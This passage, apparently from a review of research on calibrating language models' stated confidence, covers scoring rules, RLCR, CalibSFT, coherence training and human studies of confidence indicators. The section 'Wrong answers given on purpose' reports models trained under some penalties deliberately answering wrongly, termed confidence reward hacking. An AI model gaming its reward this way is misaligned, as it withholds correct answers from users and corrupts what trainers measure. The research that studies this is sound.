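The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but with natural logarithms, an honest answer with p = 0.5 has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer at 0% again does better, because it earns 0. The table shows the expected reward for honest answers under five schemes. Wherever an entry is below 0, the model would gain by giving a wrong answer on purpose.

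| Reward | p = 0 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Brier penalty alone | 0 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 0 | −0.12 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| Correctness minus logarithmic penalty | 0 | −0.31 | −0.19 | −0.07 | 0.57 |

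Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, give a general condition under which an answer more likely to be right never has a lower expected reward. Suppose an answer stated with probability q earns f(q) if right and g(q) if wrong, and that honesty maximizes the expected reward for any given answer. If the answer's probability of being right is p, an honest model's expected reward changes with p at the rate f(p) − g(p). This rate is never negative as long as a right answer never earns less than a wrong one stated with the same probability. Since f rises with q and g falls, it is enough to check this at q = 0.

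If the reward is correctness minus the Brier penalty, a right answer and a wrong answer stated at 0% both get 0. This only just meets the condition that a right answer get at least as much reward as a wrong one, and any larger weight on the penalty would break it. With twice the penalty, the right answer gets −1 and the wrong one still gets 0. The logarithmic penalty also breaks the condition, because a right answer stated at 0% loses an infinite amount.

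### Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) proved in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that correctness minus the Brier penalty has these properties, and used it to train models. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons about the question, answers it, writes an analysis of its uncertainty and then states a probability.

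Their main experiment trained the base version of Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the information it needed. For comparison, they trained the same base model on correctness alone. They also trained a separate classifier, starting from the same base model, to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right. The table includes averages over six question sets that the researchers did not use in training.

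| | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUC | Six other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness alone | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness alone, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR removed almost all of the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. But the probabilities it produced were only moderately informative. Their Brier score was 0.21, compared with about 0.235 for a model with the same accuracy that always stated 62%.

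In MIT EECS's article *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, Puri says that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration. The results support this on the six datasets other than HotpotQA, where ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. On HotpotQA, ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because accuracy rose. The model trained on correctness alone seems to have stated nearly 100% for every answer, since its accuracy and ECE add up to 1 and its AUC is 0.5. It also wasn't trained to state probabilities, because the researchers asked for them only during testing.

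The analysis of uncertainty accounts for a small part of the improvement. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09 instead of 0.03, and its answers were less than half as long. Asking the correctness-only model for the same analysis reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

On mathematics, RLCR and the classifier both had an ECE of 0.10, but the classifier had a higher AUC (0.78 compared with 0.67). RLCR caught up when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples with analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, but the model's accuracy on other subjects then fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. A practical disadvantage of the classifier is that a developer must train and run a second large model.

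RLCR also made the model's probabilities more coherent. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same HotpotQA question and added up the probabilities of the different answers, the total was usually close to 100%. On other question sets it was often above 100%, though less so than after ordinary training. Weighting each sampled answer's vote by its stated probability also gave higher accuracy than a plain majority vote.

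### Wrong answers given on purpose

Damani and colleagues tried rewards that should encourage deliberate errors but, as Tan and colleagues note, did not demonstrate such errors when training for correctness and calibration together. Tan and colleagues demonstrated them, and call the behaviour confidence reward hacking. They trained Qwen2.5 3B on four sets of questions with each of the rewards above and several others. The table shows accuracy by difficulty on two of the sets. HotpotQA-Modified again leaves out some of the paragraphs, and DeepMath contains difficult mathematics.

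| Reward | HotpotQA-Modified: easy | medium | hard | DeepMath: easy | medium | hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 39.4% | 41.9% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness minus logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
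| Brier penalty alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The HotpotQA-Modified results fit the theory well. With twice the Brier penalty, a deliberate error increases the expected reward only when p, the probability of answering correctly, is below 0.5. Accuracy with this penalty fell by about a sixth on the easy questions but by more than half on the hard ones. With the logarithmic penalty, the threshold is about 0.65, and accuracy fell more. By the end of training, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

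On DeepMath, the model gave wrong answers more often than the reward justified. After training on correctness alone, it got 53% of the easy questions right, so honest answers to some of them must have had an expected reward above 0. But with twice the Brier penalty, it got almost none of them right. On BigMath, another mathematics set, the same reward barely changed accuracy, even on hard questions that the model got right only a third of the time. The theory identifies which rewards create an incentive for deliberate errors, but it doesn't predict how strongly a model will respond to that incentive.

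Reducing the logarithmic penalty's weight and limiting the range of stated probabilities can keep the penalty from rewarding deliberate errors. With a weight of about 0.19, a right answer earns less than a wrong one only when the stated probability is below 1 in 203. Tan and colleagues found no sign of deliberate errors at that weight.

### Guessing, abstaining and thresholds

A program that checks answers marks "Unknown, 0%" as wrong, but a user may prefer that reply to a guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that the usual grading discourages such replies. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0, any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. A model trained or selected for that score will therefore learn to guess.

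They propose a penalty for wrong answers that depends on a threshold t. A right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t ÷ (1 − t). Answering is then better than abstaining if

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t) > 0, that is, if p > t.

For t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and the model should answer only if it has more than a 75% chance of being right. For t = 0, a wrong answer has no penalty, which is the usual way of grading.

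One threshold can't suit everyone, because a wrong answer matters more to a doctor than to someone doing a quiz. A stated probability lets each user apply a different threshold, and researchers have used this idea to build rewards for stated probabilities. After the model states a probability q, a program draws a threshold t at random. If q is above t, the program grades the answer with the penalty for that t. Otherwise it counts the reply as an abstention. Tan and colleagues prove that if the reward is averaged over thresholds in this way, a model never gains by making deliberate errors, whatever weights the developer gives to the different thresholds.

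RLCR is a special case. If the threshold t has density 2(1 − t), which makes low thresholds more common, then a right answer stated at q receives an average reward of 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one receives −q². These are the rewards RLCR gives, correctness minus the Brier penalty. At q = 0.6, for example, a right answer receives 0.84 and a wrong one −0.36.

The two approaches still encourage different behavior when the model is unlikely to be right. Under RLCR, a guess with a small chance of being right has a small positive expected reward, so the model should always guess and state a low probability. Under Kalai and colleagues' scheme with a fixed threshold, it should abstain if that chance is below the threshold. Tan and colleagues leave open which is better when a question lacks the necessary information.

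### Rewards that favour caution or boldness

A developer who considers overconfidence worse than underconfidence can change the weights on the thresholds. The next table shows how much expected reward a model loses by stating 70% or 30% for an answer with a 50% chance of being right.

| Weights on thresholds | Loss for stating 70% | Loss for stating 30% |
|---|---|---|
| More weight on low thresholds than in RLCR ("Overconfidence-4") | 0.022 | 0.032 |
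| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Equal weight on all thresholds ("Brier-log Hybrid") | 0.055 | 0.032 |

Honesty is optimal under all three, so a model that maximized its reward would be calibrated under any of them. The weights matter because training stops short of that maximum. Tan and colleagues trained three models of up to about 5 billion parameters, and their results generally matched what the table would suggest. Models were less overconfident when the reward put more weight on high thresholds, and those trained on correctness alone were the most overconfident. The exception was Qwen3 4B on DeepMath, where the model often failed to answer in the required format.

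Rewarding caution can reduce accuracy. Under the reward that weights all thresholds equally, Qwen2.5 3B got 33% of the easy DeepMath questions right, compared with 51% under RLCR. Tan and colleagues describe accuracy under the safe rewards as largely similar to accuracy under a reward for correctness alone, but that is not true in this case. One possible reason is that the equal-weight reward, like the logarithmic penalty, has no lower limit. A wrong answer stated at 99% earns −3.6, compared with −0.98 under RLCR, and a few very large penalties can make training unstable.

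### Supervised training on measured success

A developer can train a model on examples of good probabilities instead of rewarding it for stating them. Lin, Hilton and Evans did this with GPT-3 in 2022. They measured how often the model was right and trained it to state that figure as its confidence.

Using a measured rate as the target matters because such training teaches the model to reproduce the numbers in its examples. Suppose a model gets a question right 70% of the time, and the examples state 100% after right answers and 0% after wrong ones. If the model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, it will learn to write "100%" 70% of the time and "0%" 30% of the time. The user sees only one of these numbers, and both are misleading. If every example states 70% instead, the model learns to write 70%.

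*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) tests this approach on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. For each question, the model was trained to state the percentage of ten sampled answers that were correct, which requires an answer key despite the paper's title. The registered question was whether the trained model's stated confidence would separate right answers from wrong ones on new questions. It did not under the planned training, but a later attempt that removed a filter on the training data produced a strong positive result.

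The second result shows that the method can work, but it is weaker evidence than a successful registered test because the researcher changed the plan after learning that the original had failed. The two results also show that the choice of training examples can decide the outcome. Even the successful version doesn't establish that the model became better at judging its own knowledge. It may only have learned to state information that was already available from repeated sampling.

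### When a model hardly ever states a low probability

Reinforcement learning can only reward probabilities that the model produces. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* found that, before training, three open models stated probabilities below 50% less than 5% of the time and gave high probabilities even to most of their wrong answers.

Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right, and the model states 95% in 99 of 100 samples and 40% in the other. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the push toward a number is proportional to how often the model already states it. The push toward 40% is therefore about 25 times weaker than it would be if the model stated both numbers equally often. In a group of eight samples, there is a 92% chance that 40% doesn't appear. This is only a rough guide to RLCR, because GRPO rescales the rewards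 within each group, which strengthens the push when a rare number does appear.

The researchers trained Qwen3 8B on mathematics problems with RLCR, but the model still stated only a few different probabilities. Its accuracy was 39 points lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, while its average stated probability was only about 10 points lower. RLCR did improve discrimination on mathematics, since AUC rose from 0.719 to 0.824 in the final tests, although the researchers report that it did not rise during training.

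Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target probability halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 100% if the answer is right, or 0% if it is wrong. If the model succeeds 30% of the time, right answers get a target of 65% and wrong ones 15%. The targets still average 30%, and training on them also encourages the model to look for signs that a particular answer is wrong. They then select equal numbers of examples for each target value, so that low probabilities are no longer rare. The model learns to state low probabilities for its wrong answers, but the training leaves out the reasoning that led to them.

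The table shows averages over eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets of other questions, all after training on mathematics alone.

| Training of Qwen3 8B | Mathematics: ECE | AUC | Other subjects: ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Correctness alone | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| CalibSFT alone | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
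| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

Starting with CalibSFT improved both measures for RLCR and the four other reinforcement learning methods tested, without reducing average accuracy. On other subjects, CalibSFT alone almost halved ECE but made discrimination worse than before training. This suggests that the model had learned to state lower probabilities in general, without learning which of its answers in those subjects were wrong.

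### What models learn about their own accuracy

Calibration training would be of limited use if it worked only on questions like those in the training data, since developers can't anticipate every question. Even after CalibSFT and RLCR, ECE was twice as high on other subjects as on mathematics. The model that Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA also had a much higher ECE on the six other datasets, although its AUC was almost the same.

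In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. The questions covered medicine, arithmetic and a range of academic subjects, and the topics in the test sets differed from those in the training sets. The researchers read the predictions from a probe trained together with the network, rather than having the models state them in words.

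For each question, they compared the prediction with two quantities. One was accuracy, the token probability of the correct option. The other was consistency, which measures how concentrated the probabilities are:

consistency = 1 − (entropy of the option probabilities ÷ log of the number of options).

Consistency is 0 if all options are equally probable and 1 if one option has all the probability. A model that gives one of four options 97% and the others 1% each has a consistency of 0.88. If the 97% is on a wrong option, the model's accuracy is 1%.

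After training, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on the test sets. The models' stated estimates before training had a correlation of only 0.04, though part of this difference may come from using a probe instead of words. In arithmetic, where the test questions were very similar to the training questions, the predictions followed accuracy. For Qwen3.5 9B, they had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. In medicine, where the topics differed more, the model's predictions correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). They never fell below 25%, the chance level, even when the model reliably chose a wrong option.

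Models trained on arithmetic also switched to following consistency when the researchers tested them on medicine or academic subjects. Across all the test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the closer the prediction was to consistency instead of accuracy. (The researchers measured distance with a separate model that places similar texts near each other.)

Yax and colleagues suggest that a model learns early in training to detect how settled its own answer is, which is possible for any question, and later learns how well it does on particular topics. An outside observer could also learn the latter, and this knowledge applies only to similar questions.

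If this is right, calibration training won't help a model recognise a firmly held false belief about an unfamiliar topic, because its answers will be as consistent as if the belief were true. Consistency is still a useful signal, as the correlation of 0.81 in medicine shows. The study covers only small models that answered without reasoning, and a model that reasons might notice that such a belief conflicts with something else it knows.

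### Rewarding agreement instead of accuracy

Coherence is attractive as a training signal because it can be measured without knowing the correct answers. Andrews proposes penalties based on theorems from decision theory, each of which is zero exactly when a model's responses satisfy a standard of rationality. De Finetti's theorem gives a penalty for probabilities, Afriat's gives one for choices, and Echenique and Saito's gives one for choices under uncertainty. Andrews presents these penalties as a complement to other training signals, because a model can meet all three standards while pursuing the wrong objective or believing false things.

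Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, used supervised training for a related purpose, which was to make a model's decisions follow from its own probabilities. In one of their cases, a student has failed every course so far. Unnecessary academic support costs 100, and failing to support a student who then drops out costs 1,000. The model should offer support if the probability of dropping out is at least

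100 ÷ (100 + 1,000) = 9.1%.

The researchers asked six models of 2 to 12 billion parameters for the probability without mentioning any decision, and averaged five answers. They then trained each model to give that same probability when costs were present and to choose the action it implied. They never used the actual outcomes as targets.

Before training, when the models answered without written reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability stated in the same reply. Mentioning costs also shifted the stated probabilities by 16 to 24 points, after an adjustment for random variation. Training reduced this shift to between 2 and 12 points and made contradictory decisions less frequent in every model.

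The trained models kept their probabilities stable when the costs were described in unfamiliar ways, but the remaining shift was two to three times as large in unfamiliar subjects. They could choose the right action in unfamiliar subjects, but did much worse when the costs appeared in a kind of description left out of training, such as a bet or an insurance premium, getting 16 to 43% of those decisions wrong. Training with written calculations gave better decisions overall, but on such descriptions three of the six models did worse than they had before training, when they were simply told to reason step by step.

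Yamin and colleagues also removed one or both costs from some cases, so that no decision could be justified. Untrained models without written reasoning correctly identified what was missing, if anything, in 11 to 43% of cases, and trained ones did so in 85 to nearly 100%. The trained models were less good at making the decision when no cost was missing. For five of the six models, the best results came from using one trained model to check for missing costs and another to make the decision.

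None of this makes the probabilities more accurate, because the targets are the model's own earlier estimates. If a model overestimates the risk that students will drop out, it learns to act consistently on that overestimate.

### How coherence training can go wrong

A further risk of training directly against incoherence is that a model can become perfectly coherent while ignoring the facts. The preprint *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) reports training runs in which this happened.

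Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5 1.5B to answer factual questions, with an added penalty equal to the profit a bettor could guarantee against its probabilities. These were the probabilities the model assigned to answer tokens such as "yes" and "true", not probabilities it stated. The bettor could exploit contradictions between a statement and its negation, or between a yes-or-no question in Russian and the equivalent true-or-false question in English. Dragonevskiy argues that ordinary text prediction can't remove contradictions of the second kind, between different ways of asking the same question. If authors who assert a claim tend to write in a different style from those who deny it, a network that predicts their text perfectly will give the claim different probabilities in the two styles.

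The penalty almost eliminated contradictions between statements and their negations, but two of the four training runs collapsed. The models from those runs were coherent but did no better than chance on questions that required combining two comparisons. In some cases, all the probabilities had moved to 50%. In others, they were extreme and consistent with one another but had little relation to the truth.

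Dragonevskiy then added a Brier penalty for statements whose truth was known. The table shows the guaranteed profit for a total stake of 1, as a median for negations and a mean for the two question formats.

| Training | Profit from negations | Profit from question formats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.097 |
| Factual questions only | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| With Brier penalty | 0.118 | 0.137 |
| With Brier penalty and bettor | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

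With both penalties, eight of ten runs met the registered standard for stability, and one of the other two narrowly missed it. Accuracy on new facts was 84.8%, compared with 83.2% after training on factual questions alone. The Brier penalty accounts for part of the improvement on negations, but only the bettor reduced contradictions between formats. The method therefore still needs some known answers, which makes coherence less appealing as a training signal.

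Correcting the untrained model's probabilities afterwards took less compute than training but was less reliable. Forcing the probabilities of each statement and its negation to be consistent raised accuracy from 52.7% to 61.2%, while forcing probabilities to be consistent across formats lowered it from 50.0% to 46.8%.

The training was also less stable in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Contradictions between statements and their negations disappeared, but accuracy on facts fell to 51% in one of four runs. Dragonevskiy suggests that the penalty weights need adjusting for each model size.

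Before any of this training, the larger model had seemed almost perfectly coherent, with a median profit of 0.0001 over several kinds of related statements. But it was close to certain about almost everything, not just the facts it knew, and at least nine tenths of its probabilities were above about 95% or below about 5%. By contrast, SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from another developer, was much less certain about invented people and objects than about real ones.

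Some contradictions were large despite the low median. When Dragonevskiy looked only at negations and paraphrases, the 7-billion-parameter model's median profit was close to zero for questions about capital cities, but 0.43 for the heights of mountains and 0.48 for the lengths of rivers. The maximum is 0.5, which a model reaches when it assigns a probability of 1 to both a statement and its negation.

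## Studies of how people read and use stated probabilities

A model that states 70% for answers that are right 70% of the time can still mislead a reader who misunderstands the number. Researchers have therefore studied how people interpret probabilities expressed in numbers or words, and whether they act on them sensibly.

### What readers take a confidence rating to mean

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) report three studies of factuality indicators, their term for confidence ratings or sources shown with a chatbot's answer. In the first, they interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 and showed them mock-ups of a chat about a medicine's side effects. The mock-ups included ratings such as "high confidence" or "85%".

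All eight interviewees wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a confidence rating meant. Some took the percentage as the probability that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

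Suppose an answer contains ten statements and has a rating of 85%. A reader who takes this as the share of statements that are accurate will expect one or two errors. Another reader may take it as the share drawn from the source, which doesn't indicate whether the source is right. A developer can calibrate the number for only one of these meanings at a time.

The second study was a survey of 1,000 US adults who used a chatbot at least once a month. For health questions, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident, compared with 59% for everyday questions such as recipes. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways to check an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the sources the chatbot gave.

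### Ratings before and after people learn the truth

In the third study, 5,151 US adults each looked at one screenshot of a chatbot's answer for at least 30 seconds. The chatbot had been asked about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood pressure medicine. Its answer was correct in half of the conditions and wrong in the other half, with errors such as a starting dose five times too high. Some screenshots had no indicator, and others had a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a more prominent label in its own speech bubble, source icons, or source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence.

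On a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate), people rated high-confidence answers 3.77 on average and low-confidence answers 3.62. The rating for low-confidence answers is surprisingly high, because a reader who took 30% confidence as the chance that the answer was right should have rated it below the middle of the scale. These averages combine all four ways of expressing confidence, but the effect of high or low confidence did not differ significantly between them.

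People were also poor at detecting errors on their own. Correct answers averaged 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63, so a reliable indicator could have helped a great deal. The experiment couldn't test this, because the researchers paired both high and low confidence with correct and wrong answers alike, which meant the stated confidence contained no information about which answers were right.

At first, people trusted the chatbot slightly more when they saw a confidence label or source icons than when they saw a percentage, although most of the people interviewed had said they preferred percentages. The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right and asked again. This time the type of indicator had no statistically significant effect on trust, while correctness accounted for almost half of the variation.

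Indicators may still be useful despite this result, because a confidence rating is meant to help readers before they know whether an answer is correct. Once they have been told that the answer is wrong, the rating adds no information about it. In ordinary use nobody tells them, so the first set of judgments is more relevant, though the effects there were also small.

Warren and colleagues also report that trust fell more after the revelation when the chatbot had expressed high confidence, by 0.57 points compared with 0.41. They suggest that developers should prefer cautious indicators, because people punish confident errors. But people who saw high confidence generally began with a better opinion of the chatbot, so their trust could fall further and still end at the same level. The difference was also nearly the same whether the answer was right or wrong.

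### Confidence that people attribute to a silent machine

Many chatbot answers state no confidence, so readers have to infer it. In research on advice between people, those who believe an adviser is confident are more likely to ask for advice, according to *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025).

In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming (2026) tested how people infer an agent's confidence from its behaviour alone. In most of their seven experiments, participants watched an agent choose which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern, then rated how confident the agent seemed from 0 to 100. Participants were told that the agent was either another person or a machine. The researchers generated both agents' choices and response times in the same way, so the agents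 differed only in how they were described and, in two experiments, in how they were pictured.

| What the agent did | "Another person" | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Found the pattern, with human-like accuracy and timing | 46 | 54 |
| Found the pattern, with fast, regular timing | 52 | 64 |
| The same, but called an algorithm and not pictured | 48 | 57 |
| Judged which of two countries had more people, or fewer | 59 | 63 |
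| Named the emotion on a face | 70 | 70 |

Participants attributed more confidence to the machine in the first four experiments in the table, but showed no overall difference for emotions. Colombatto and Fleming suspected that people expect machines to be good at detecting patterns and less good at reading faces. To test whether such expectations affect how confident a machine seems, they showed participants two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. Both were then right 65% of the time, but participants still rated the previously better one as more confident (59 versus 55).

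The researchers call the difference an illusion of confidence in AI. The ratings show that a label can change how confident an agent seems even when its behaviour is the same, but they don't show whether people overestimate the machine's confidence or underestimate the person's. Participants also thought that agents who answered faster were more confident. This could mislead chatbot users, because a chatbot's response time also depends on things like how busy the company's computers are.

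Another experiment let participants change their own choice after seeing the adviser's. The paper reports that they changed it more often when the advice came from an algorithm than from a person, but its figures are inconsistent. The averages it gives convert to 87% for the algorithm and 61% for the person, yet participants changed their choice in only 30% of disagreements overall. If the averages instead describe how often participants kept their first choice, they fit the 30% much better, but then participants followed the algorithm less often than the person. This result needs checking against the data before anyone relies on it.

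HotHardware's article *The Confidence Trap* presents the research as explaining why people overestimate the accuracy of "smooth-talking AI". The machines in the experiments did not talk, and participants rated the machines' confidence rather than their accuracy. The results may apply to chatbots, but fluent text could add to the effect or replace it.

### What "possible" means to people

People disagree more about what probability words mean than about what numerical probabilities mean. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which people used and understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. If a model used the word only for claims that are true 42% of the time, it would be calibrated for the average reader, but readers at the low and high extremes would be wrong by 25 and 47 percentage points.

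The same person may also read a word like "possible" differently in different contexts. People take such words to mean a higher probability when the event is common or serious. In one study, they read "possible" as a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, although the two were equally common. This makes sense in conversation, because speakers often soften bad news out of politeness and listeners correct for it. If a model doesn't soften bad news, readers who make the same correction will overestimate the risk.

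Numbers are less ambiguous than words, but readers don't always take them literally. They tend to read 50% as an approximation that could mean 47%, whereas 52% suggests precision. A model's estimate of 52% may therefore seem more precise than it is.

### Where models learn such words, and how they use them

Models learn words like "possible" from human text, where writers use them for many reasons besides doubt. Ulmer and colleagues counted these words in several collections of text and found that their frequency depends heavily on the kind of text. A model that predicts text well will learn these patterns, so it may hedge because a passage resembles a genre in which people often hedge. The counts make this explanation plausible, but they can't show which texts led a model to write "perhaps" in a particular answer.

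The researchers also tested five commercial models and found that the subject and the conversation strongly influenced the models' choice of words. Calibration errors reached 44%. Some models tended to use strengthening words when their answers were right and weakening words when they were wrong, while others tended to do the opposite.

A model might still use uncertainty words consistently in its own way. If its "perhaps" always meant 80%, a reader could learn that. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for this kind of consistency in 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They instructed the models to use at most one uncertainty word or phrase per sentence, then measured confidence by agreement among sampled answers. If a model writes "The bridge probably opened in 1932" and two of ten further answers contradict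 this, the sentence has a confidence of 0.8. The value of "probably" for that model and question set is the average confidence of all sentences containing the word.

The table shows how well these values predicted the confidence of new sentences from the same question set and from different ones. It also shows the rank correlation between the words' order in one question set and in another, first with unhedged sentences counted as a "word" and then without them.

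| | Average error, same set | Average error, different set | Agreement in order | Without unhedged sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

Even within one question set, sentences with the same word vary in confidence, so some error is unavoidable. The increase between the first two columns shows that the words' values also change with the subject. For GPT-5, which is not in the table, the error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. The last two columns show that most of these models reliably distinguish hedged sentences from unhedged ones but rank the hedges much less consistently. Different words also had similar values within a question set, so replacing "possibly" with "probably" often told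 the reader little.

Agreement among samples is not the same as accuracy. Liu and Cohan compared the words' values with accuracy only across whole question sets, and found a positive correlation for every model, ranging from 0.07 to 0.70. The same word therefore tends to accompany firmer answers in subjects the model is good at, but this doesn't show that, within a subject, answers with "probably" are right more often than answers with "possibly".

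Replacing each phrase with the model's measured accuracy, as Tian and colleagues did for GPT-4, is less useful if a phrase's meaning changes between subjects. A developer then needs a separate conversion table for each subject, and a reader who has learned how often a model's "likely" answers are correct in history may misjudge its medical answers.

### Defining calibration by what the reader believes

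A long answer makes conversion harder still, since it contains many claims and may express doubt about each in a different way. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) call a model's text calibrated if its readers make calibrated forecasts, which avoids assigning a probability to each phrase. In their example, a doctor reads a model's note about a patient and then estimates the probability of each possible diagnosis. The usual condition for calibration then applies to the probability that the doctor gives the preferred diagnosis, not to one that the model states.

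This makes calibration depend on the reader. If one reader takes "likely" to mean 60% and another 85%, a text that uses the word can't be calibrated for both. A text could even state the wrong numbers and count as calibrated if its readers discounted them by the right amount.

The definition can also serve as a training reward. After someone reads the text and divides 100% among the possible answers, the model receives the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the true answer. A model can gain from a deliberate error under a Brier penalty alone, but not under this reward. If the text names only a false answer, the reader has no reason to give the true one any probability, and the penalty is very large. An unsure model does better by describing several possibilities with suitable probabilities.

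In 2024, Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, with this reward. They first sampled many paragraphs on each topic and had a larger model summarise them, so that a claim found in 90% of the samples might appear with "90%" confidence. They fine-tuned Llama on the summaries, then applied reinforcement learning, using other networks to simulate a reader's forecasts.

Readers of the trained model's output had a much lower calibration error than readers of a version trained only to be factual, and their accuracy was similar or better. On trivia questions, this held for both people and simulated readers. It also held for simulated readers on science questions and short biographies, which were not part of the training. But readers were told to ignore what they already knew. A real doctor would combine the note with other knowledge, and the resulting forecast might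 be better or worse calibrated.

### Trust and good decisions

Most of these studies measure beliefs or impressions, and higher trust doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. Suppose a person working alone is right 60% of the time. A model rates half of its answers as high confidence, and is right on 80% of those and 40% of the rest. If the person accepts only the high-confidence answers and answers the other questions alone, 70% of the final decisions will be right. If the person instead accepts a random half of the model's answers, only 60% will be. A measure of average trust would not detect this difference, because the person relies on the model equally often in both cases.

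*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) directly measured the decisions people made when a system gave them recommendations with confidence scores. People were more likely to accept a recommendation with a high score, even when it was wrong. Badly calibrated low scores led people to reject correct advice. Scores can therefore do harm by being too low as well as too high, which is a reason to be careful with the suggestion that indicators should simply be cautious.

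Participants also found the system more useful when its scores were high. They valued good calibration too, so the two preferences conflict when a system is often wrong. The labelers whose choices train reward models seem to have a similar preference for confident answers.

The stakes in an experiment may affect how much attention people pay. Participants in the study by Warren and colleagues were not going to take the medicine and had no decision to make, which the researchers acknowledge may have weakened the effects. Someone facing a real choice might read a 30% rating more carefully, or ignore it and call a doctor.

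Experience with a model may also affect how people interpret its stated probabilities. Someone who uses the same chatbot every day could learn that its "90%" answers are right only 60% of the time and adjust, which a study participant who sees one screenshot cannot do. But even daily users may have little chance to learn this, because many wrong answers go unnoticed and the same stated confidence may correspond to a different accuracy on another topic.

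## Should the correction be made in the reward model?

Readers have few chances to learn how far to discount a model's stated probabilities, so developers have to correct them. Developers can repair the reward model, replace its score or add another reward to it, adjust the probabilities after training, or ask the model for them in a different way.

### The case for repairing the reward model

Developers use reward models for reinforcement learning, for picking the best of several sampled answers, and for selecting text to train later models. A bias in the reward model affects all three.

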